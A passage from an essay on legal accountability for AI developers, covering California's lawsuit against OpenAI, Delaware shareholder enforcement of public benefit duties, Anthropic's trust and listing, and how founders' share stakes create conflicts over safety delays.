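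No court has ruled on those allegations yet. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and has promised stronger safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its spokesman objected that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

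Public nuisance law doesn't depend on a developer's promises, so if California wins on that ground, the reasoning could apply to a company that had never claimed to serve humanity. That win would do less to settle what OpenAI's fiduciary duty means. Bonta could also use the 2025 agreement to ask whether directors had let money influence a safety decision, which would test that duty.

Anthropic has no charitable mission for an attorney general to protect, but general laws on dangerous conduct and unfair business apply to it too. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other developers by the end of September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

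Delaware's corporation statute separately lets shareholders sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with its public purpose if they hold at least 2 percent of its shares. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in spring 2026, the 2 percent threshold for a private company would have been about $17 billion. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, an investor would need about 20,600 shares to meet the $2 million threshold.

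Anthropic's listing has therefore given thousands of pension funds the chance to enforce its public purpose. A universal owner that feared an AI catastrophe could buy shares, directly or through its index fund manager, and sue if the directors ignored that purpose. It would probably lose unless the directors had behaved very badly. The statute protects an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest if a person of sound judgment could have approved it. It also provides that the company's public purpose does not give directors a duty to outsiders.

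| Who might act | OpenAI | Anthropic | American private pension plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public officials | Attorneys general of Delaware and California, under the 2025 terms; regulators, under general law | Attorneys general and regulators, under general law | Department of Labor |
| Owners or members | Shareholders with 2 percent, for the balancing duty | Shareholders with $2 million of stock, for the balancing duty | Members with a financial stake in the result |
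| Everyone else | No general right to enforce the mission | No general right to enforce the mission | No right to enforce the plan's duties |

Anthropic's trustees need supervision too. The trust agreement reportedly lets the company and groups of shareholders with large, long-standing holdings enforce the trust. Their money is at stake when a precaution is expensive, so they are more likely to complain about too much caution than too little.

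People injured by an AI system can still sue for their own losses, and the prospect of such claims may make developers more careful. Lawsuits are valuable after a cyberattack, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. For the worst dangers, somebody has to be able to intervene while the only evidence is a missed test or an overruled safety committee. At present, that power rests mostly with a few American officials.

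### When the steward owns shares

Anthropic's seven founders together own a stake worth about $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers. A safety measure that lowered the company's value by 5 percent would therefore cost them about $7.5 billion. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). If they keep that promise, only about $1.5 billion of the loss would come out of the wealth they meant to keep. That would reduce their conflict of interest, but $1.5 billion is still enough to make most people doubt their impartiality.

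The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. The same measure would cost it $6.5 billion it could have spent on charity. Its directors can sincerely believe that a higher share price serves humanity. The rule against weighing shareholders' interests is valuable here because the Foundation is itself a shareholder.

Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing, since their share carries no right to profits and they can't sell it. The trust is better designed than the Foundation in this respect. But the founders and employees, who have a great deal to lose, may together be able to overrule the trustees.

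A listing sharpens the conflict because the market prices the company every day. The founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, in the offering. Most other existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of their shares, according to The Tech Portal, and the founders must wait up to a year. An employee who hopes to buy a house by selling her shares would have less money for it if the company delayed its next model before she could sell. Anthropic must also pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It has enough cash to cover those payments during a pause, but its investors would notice the cost.

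According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if its shares suffer in the near term. Shareholders who bought after reading that warning would find it harder to argue that the company had deceived them about safety delays.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the same filing acknowledges that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Yet Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. An investor could conclude from this that the danger is part of the business plan she would be funding.

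She also bears only part of that danger as a shareholder. Anthropic has warned that the damages from a catastrophic accident might be too large to insure, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If an accident did $20 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.1 trillion could pay for less than 6 percent of it. The rest would fall on everyone else, including the pension funds that own Anthropic shares as a small part of a market-wide portfolio.
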